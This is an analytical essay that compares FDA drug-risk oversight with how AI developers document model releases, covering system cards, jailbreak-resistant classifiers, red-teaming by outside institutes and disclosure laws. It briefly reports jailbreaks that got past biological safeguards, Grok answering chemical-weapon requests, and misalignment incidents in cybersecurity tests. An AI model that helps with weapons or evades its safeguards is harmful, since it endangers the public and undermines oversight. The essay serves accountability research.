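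Patients accept some of a drug's risk in return for its benefit. But if an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, almost all of the victims would be people who got nothing from the model or never agreed to the risk. An assessment that covered only the AI company's customers would leave out nearly all of the harm.

### Restricting who can get the drug

A regulator can restrict who prescribes, dispenses and takes a pill instead of changing the pill itself. Under a 2007 law, the FDA can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) if it decides that a drug's benefits won't outweigh its risks without one. It can do this at approval, or later if new safety information appears.

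A mild REMS may require only that the manufacturer send information to doctors. A strict one can require doctors to complete training, pharmacies to be certified, and patients to have a laboratory test before each supply. These programmes resemble trusted access to AI models. The law also requires the FDA not to burden patients' access unduly.

The manufacturer has to assess whether the programme is working at least by 18 months, three years and seven years after it begins. The FDA can use these assessments to tighten, loosen or end the programme. A fixed schedule is useful because the manufacturer has to look at the evidence even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

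The programme for fast-acting fentanyl shows why it matters what the assessments measure. These products treat sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take strong opioids every day. The same dose can stop the breathing of someone whose body isn't used to opioids. From 2012, a single risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) covered all of these products. Doctors had to pass a knowledge test and enrol, and pharmacies and outpatients had to enrol too.

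*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) draws on nearly 5,000 pages of records obtained under freedom of information law. In surveys, most doctors and pharmacists knew that only patients used to opioids should receive these fentanyl products. But between 34.6% and 55.4% of patients who received them were not used to opioids. These figures come from insurance records, which can miss medicines that a patient paid for in cash or got in hospital, so the true share may have been lower. Even if it was half as high, the programme was failing at its main task of keeping the products from patients who were not used to opioids.

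The surveys measured whether people knew the rule, and the prescription records showed whether they followed it. A developer that vets biologists could make the same mistake if it reported how many users passed its checks but didn't find out what those users did afterwards.

The poor results were in the programme's own assessment reports, so the FDA and the manufacturers had them years before the study came out. In December 2020 the agency changed the programme. For each outpatient prescription, doctors now had to document that the patient was used to opioids, and pharmacies had to check this before dispensing. Manufacturers had to set up a registry to track harm to patients.

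## What developers put on record when they release a model

The fentanyl programme was failing, but its scheduled assessments recorded this, so outsiders could eventually obtain the evidence. When an AI developer releases a model, the public record is usually a system card, sometimes with a separate report on safeguards. The developer decides what goes into both.

### Release records from 2025 and 2026

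Anthropic's record for Claude Opus 4 is unusually full. The system card describes the release process and the decision to put Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2. Anthropic also published one report on activating ASL-3 and another on the safeguards. It had begun preparing ASL-3 before any model needed it.

In its safeguards report, Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks. It uses classifiers to block harmful exchanges as they happen, and more powerful ones to search for jailbreak attempts afterwards. Some users can access a version without the blocking classifiers. Red-team results for the classifiers don't show how much risk those users pose, which depends on how carefully Anthropic selects them.

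The protections were meant to stop individuals and small groups, not states. The security standard also did not cover employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the model's parameters. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, AI Lab Watch objects that an outsider who hacks one of these employees would get the same access, and that Anthropic added the exclusion just before it had to meet the standard. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and the outside testers who had examined the model had no vote.

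OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent has better outside evidence because it includes the UK AI Security Institute's seven universal attacks. OpenAI claimed to have sufficiently minimised the risk from people working with known threats. It made no such claim about attackers creating novel threats, since it treated the model as High rather than Critical. The Safety Advisory Group relied on a longer, unpublished report, so the public card only summarises the case that OpenAI accepted. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI didn't specify which kinds of thieves its security could stop.

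By 2026 Anthropic often justified a release in its records by comparing the model with an earlier one. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model's chemical and biological risk was no higher than Mythos 5's and "therefore" applied the same ASL-3 protections as for Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison does not by itself justify this choice, because the Mythos models are for customers in trusted access programmes, and a risk that is acceptable among vetted customers may not be acceptable among the general public. Anthropic would also have to show that Opus 4.8's protections are strong enough for a model that might be as dangerous as Mythos 5.

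The card for Claude Opus 5.5, like the one for Opus 5, treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. It therefore excludes attackers seeking novel weapons, on the grounds that the model can't help them enough.

That claim is hard to check. Anterola and colleagues note that version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, unlike earlier versions, doesn't name in advance the tests that would show a model had crossed a threshold. They also report Anthropic's admission that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" provide significant help if the wording of the threshold for novel weapons is taken "at face value". Anthropic may be right that the wording was too broad, but outsiders can't hold the company to a threshold it doesn't read literally.

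Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to a regulator's file. One that covers Claude Opus 4.6 has a separate chapter on known chemical and biological weapons. Its chapter on automated AI research describes the threat, the relevant models and the safeguards, lists changes since the previous report, and ends with an overall assessment and a look ahead. Keeping this order in every report would make changes in an argument much easier to notice.

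In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that it had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic didn't attach a number to either rating, and it still released the models.

Google DeepMind and xAI disclosed much less in 2025. AI Lab Watch found that DeepMind didn't specify in its report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that classifiers block harmful answers. xAI released Grok 4 in July but didn't announce until August that the model had dangerous capabilities and needed safeguards. It reported that the model answered 1% of harmful requests when testers used a jailbreak, but it published no results from outside testers. AI Lab Watch found that Grok would still answer direct requests about making a chemical weapon, though it acknowledged that xAI might have kept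 its filters narrow on purpose. DeepMind has since published separate, fuller safety reports, including one for Gemini 3 Pro, so the criticism of DeepMind may be out of date.

### The records beside a drug review

The table compares three of these records with the FDA's review of a new drug. "Partial" means the item appears only in a weaker form or in a related policy.

| Item | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Anthropic's 2026 cards and Risk Reports | FDA drug review |
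|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion fixed in advance | Partial: standard in words | Partial: "sufficiently minimize" | Partial: threshold named, tests not | Partial: legal standard in words |
| Assumptions on effort, detection and repair | Present, with repair times | Present | Partial: relies on earlier protections | Partial: effort, for abuse-deterrent drugs |
| Uncertainties | Present | Present | Present | Present, in their own column |
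| Benefits weighed against risk | Absent | Absent | Partial: required by policy | Present |
| Dissent | Absent | Absent | Unclear | Present |
| Named approver | Partial: roles | Partial: committee and leadership | Partial: roles | Present: signed |
| Conditions after release | Partial: company's own plan | Partial: company's own plan | Partial: company's own plan | Present: the FDA can require studies |
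| Trigger for reopening | Partial: protections may be lifted | Partial: in a later framework | Partial: one rating revised | Present |

For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, AI Lab Watch's description settles only the row on effort, detection and repair, which would be absent.

Like the AI developers, the FDA has no number for acceptable risk (first row), though drug companies set success criteria for individual trials in advance. The AI records also cover assumptions and uncertainties well, and Anthropic's repair times for Opus 4 are more specific than most of what a drug review contains about misuse.

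The gap is widest in the rows about the release decision. Developers report how a classifier performed but not whether anyone on the committee thought it performed too poorly. For Opus 4, the change Anthropic explicitly foresaw was removing the protections if later tests showed the model didn't need them. It would have been at least as useful to name the findings that would make Anthropic withdraw the model.

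### What STREAM found missing

Even the test results, which developers document best, often lack the details needed to interpret them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies and elsewhere. Developers following it would report basic facts such as the number of questions, the model version and human experts' scores. They would also report what result would have changed their conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether those staff disagreed.

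Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, then all three authors settled the differences and sent the results to the companies for comment. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part. No single report came close to that:

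| Report | Most criteria met for any one test, at least in part |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. No company gave an example question from its benchmarks, a full account of how it had tried to bring out the model's best performance, or concrete conditions under which it would have reached a different conclusion.

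These omissions can hide a real change in capability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. In the harder format that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably reached its ceiling, so a reader who didn't know about the change of format would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

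Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one test, the human scores came from a harder format than the model's, so that comparison favors the model.

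The review covered three reports from the spring of 2025, and its three authors had all helped write the standard. A more serious limitation for judging a release is that STREAM covers benchmarks of what a model can do and leaves out red-teaming, so a company could meet every criterion without disclosing anything about how well its safeguards work.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, addressed safeguards in June 2026. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations. Three of them, described earlier, concern shared benchmarks, standard reports on how easily people can bypass safeguards, and separate assessments for each major way of offering a model. The other four are:

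- Specify how the safeguards must strengthen as the model becomes more helpful, even within one capability tier.
- Report how new findings lead to a reassessment of the safeguards.
- Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
- Add other oversight wherever those researchers get looser restrictions.

Judging each deployment separately would greatly change what developers put on record. Suppose a company offers one model through a chatbot with strict filters, through a cloud partner that keeps no data, and to vetted biologists without filters. A single statement that the model's safeguards are adequate would cover three very different risks. The filters don't apply to the biologists, and account monitoring is of little use where nobody keeps the data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* goes further and recommends testing the agent and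 its tools together, including whether somebody can interrupt the system, because a model may do more with laboratory software than it can by itself.

Strengthening safeguards within a tier addresses a weakness of broad thresholds. Two models can both be rated High, or both CB-1, even though one is far more helpful to an attacker. If the required safeguards depend only on the label, the risk can rise for years without developers having to improve them.

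GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine results on filters, access controls and monitoring into one judgement about which attackers a deployment can resist. This is closer to what a decision-maker needs than a refusal rate, but its usefulness depends on how the results are combined. If a deployment scored 9 out of 10 for its filters and 1 for its monitoring, the average of 5 would look mediocre but tolerable, even though an attacker who got past the filters would have almost no chance of being caught. Requiring a minimum score for each part would avoid this problem, but it might penalise a small trusted-access programme that has no filters because it vets its users carefully.

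GovAI acknowledges that the seven recommendations aren't a complete method for deciding whether safeguards are adequate. Current tests mostly cover the model and its filters, so a composite level would have to combine fairly good data on those with weak data on access controls and monitoring.

### What the law requires companies to report

Under the EU Code of Practice, a company sends the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The company also has to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. The report is the closest thing in AI law to a drug application, but the company doesn't need the AI Office's approval before releasing the model.

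California's SB 53 requires a public transparency report with each new frontier model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove details that would endanger public safety or reveal trade secrets, but they must explain the removal and keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois will also require audits from 2028.

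An audit is only as demanding as the standard it applies. If an auditor checks whether a company followed its own policy, and the policy requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" risk, the company can fail almost only by skipping the paperwork. The audit would still be useful for catching that, but passing it wouldn't establish that the safeguards were good enough.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes a model report and, for models covered by the EU's AI Act, updates it if something materially undermines the basis for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses that increase the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

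The six-month check is a good idea, but OpenAI's exceptions weaken it. No update is necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. But safeguards can get worse while capabilities stay the same, and Marshall and colleagues saw GPT-5.5's refusal rate drop within weeks. A new model also doesn't make the old one safer if customers can still use it. The general duty to update should cover a serious failure, but only after somebody has noticed it, and a scheduled review is supposed to find problems that nobody has noticed.

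OpenAI also assigns responsibility to two legal entities, OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU, where the Irish company's board oversees the risk. A court can see from this which company to pursue, but the public can't see which person accepted the risk of a particular model.

### Who checks from outside

The UK AI Security Institute has done some of the most useful outside testing of biological safeguards. It grew out of a 2023 meeting between then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it (Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*).

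The institute can find and report jailbreaks, but it can't block a release. It also can't insist on testing the repaired version, which is why the ChatGPT agent card doesn't show whether the institute could still have jailbroken the final system. A better record would include the outside tester's conclusion about the released version, in the tester's own words.

Outside testing can also leave out the biological safeguards. Anthropic reports that METR's tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were consistent with its own assessment. But METR is best known for measuring how well models carry out long tasks on their own, so its agreement can't replace an attempt to break the biology filters. Companies also use bounties to test such safeguards. OpenAI offers $50,000 to vetted applicants who try to break its biological safeguards, according to Hindustan Times.

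The UK also announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent non-profit that will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Hindustan Times says the lab also aims to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the government's announcement gives it no role in testing models or their safeguards. If the lab succeeds, it will mainly reduce casualties from an attack.

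The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, largely in computing and model credits. This is a sensible way to fund vaccine research, but it would be a bad way to fund a body that judged the two companies' safeguards, because they would supply up to two-thirds of its initial resources.

SecureBio argues that the United States has no durable system for examining frontier models before release. Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies early access to Mythos so they could fix weaknesses in their computer systems. SecureBio calls this an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

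### How far the comparison with medicine goes

Attackers learn, so evidence about an AI safeguard goes out of date more readily than a study of a drug's effects on the liver. Medicine has some experience of this problem. Regulators had to look at what happened after approval when people found new ways to abuse opioids and when researchers attacked pacemakers. Safeguard approvals should therefore expire. If a red team finished its work in March, the record could require another round by September and state what would happen to the model if nobody carried it out.

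The lack of data on catastrophes is a deeper difference. Three years without an AI-assisted biological catastrophe would, on their own, rule out only a rate above about one a year, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years without one.

Records can include smaller predictions that events will test, though these can't replace the missing data. A developer could predict how long the next universal jailbreak will take to find, how soon its staff will notice and how long the repair will take. If it predicted a ten-day repair and needed 40 days, it would have to recalculate the risk. Repeated bad predictions would be a strong reason to distrust its estimate of the risk of catastrophe, though good ones wouldn't prove that estimate right.

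Benefits and harms also fall on different people. Suppose an AI model speeds up research that saves 100 lives a year but creates a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss is 20 lives a year, so the model appears to save a net 80. But the patients who benefit didn't get the potential victims' consent, and in nearly every year the benefit will seem to come without any harm. Medicine offers a partial precedent, because the FDA has begun to count harm from opioids to people who never took them. A developer's release record could list separately who benefits and who bears the risk, but a company is poorly placed to accept that risk on behalf of people who aren't its customers.

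Developers can reasonably object that a detailed record might help attackers. A list of the questions on which filters perform worst would show attackers what to ask. Drug regulators have the same problem with tampering, and device makers keep their full risk files confidential. For AI, McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving dangerous details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that body. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous parts such as the name of a virus removed.

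Confidential filing creates a risk of theft, because an archive of working jailbreaks would be valuable to attackers. To reduce that risk, the independent body could receive the evidence that an attack worked without keeping the exact method. It would also need to be free to say publicly when the evidence didn't support the company's claim, because otherwise its approval would add very little.

However, secrecy can't explain most of what is missing. The research organisation Epoch AI examined recent model cards, and its paper *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that concern about dangerous information is unlikely to be the full reason why so many methods and results are opaque. The table supports this conclusion, because an attacker learns nothing useful from the name of the person who approved a release, the fact that two of seven committee members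 objected, or the date of the next review.

No regulator approves the release of an AI model, and this is the most damaging difference from drug approval. An FDA reviewer's reasons are credible partly because the reviewer could have refused approval. An AI company justifies a product it already wants to sell, and it usually publishes its reasons on the day of release, too late for critics to affect the decision. Readers also rarely see a case for release that failed, whereas the European Medicines Agency's reports include such cases.

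Medical device makers also judge their own risks under ISO 14971, and their files are still useful because somebody can inspect them later. This is a fair reason for AI developers to keep better records now, before any regulator has the power to block a model. But later inspection works best when mistakes are survivable, and records have failed in medicine even with a regulator in place. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market, and many patients faced a higher risk of heart disease in the meantime. An AI regulator that saw only what developers chose to send could be misled in the same way, so it would need the power to run its own tests and refuse a release.
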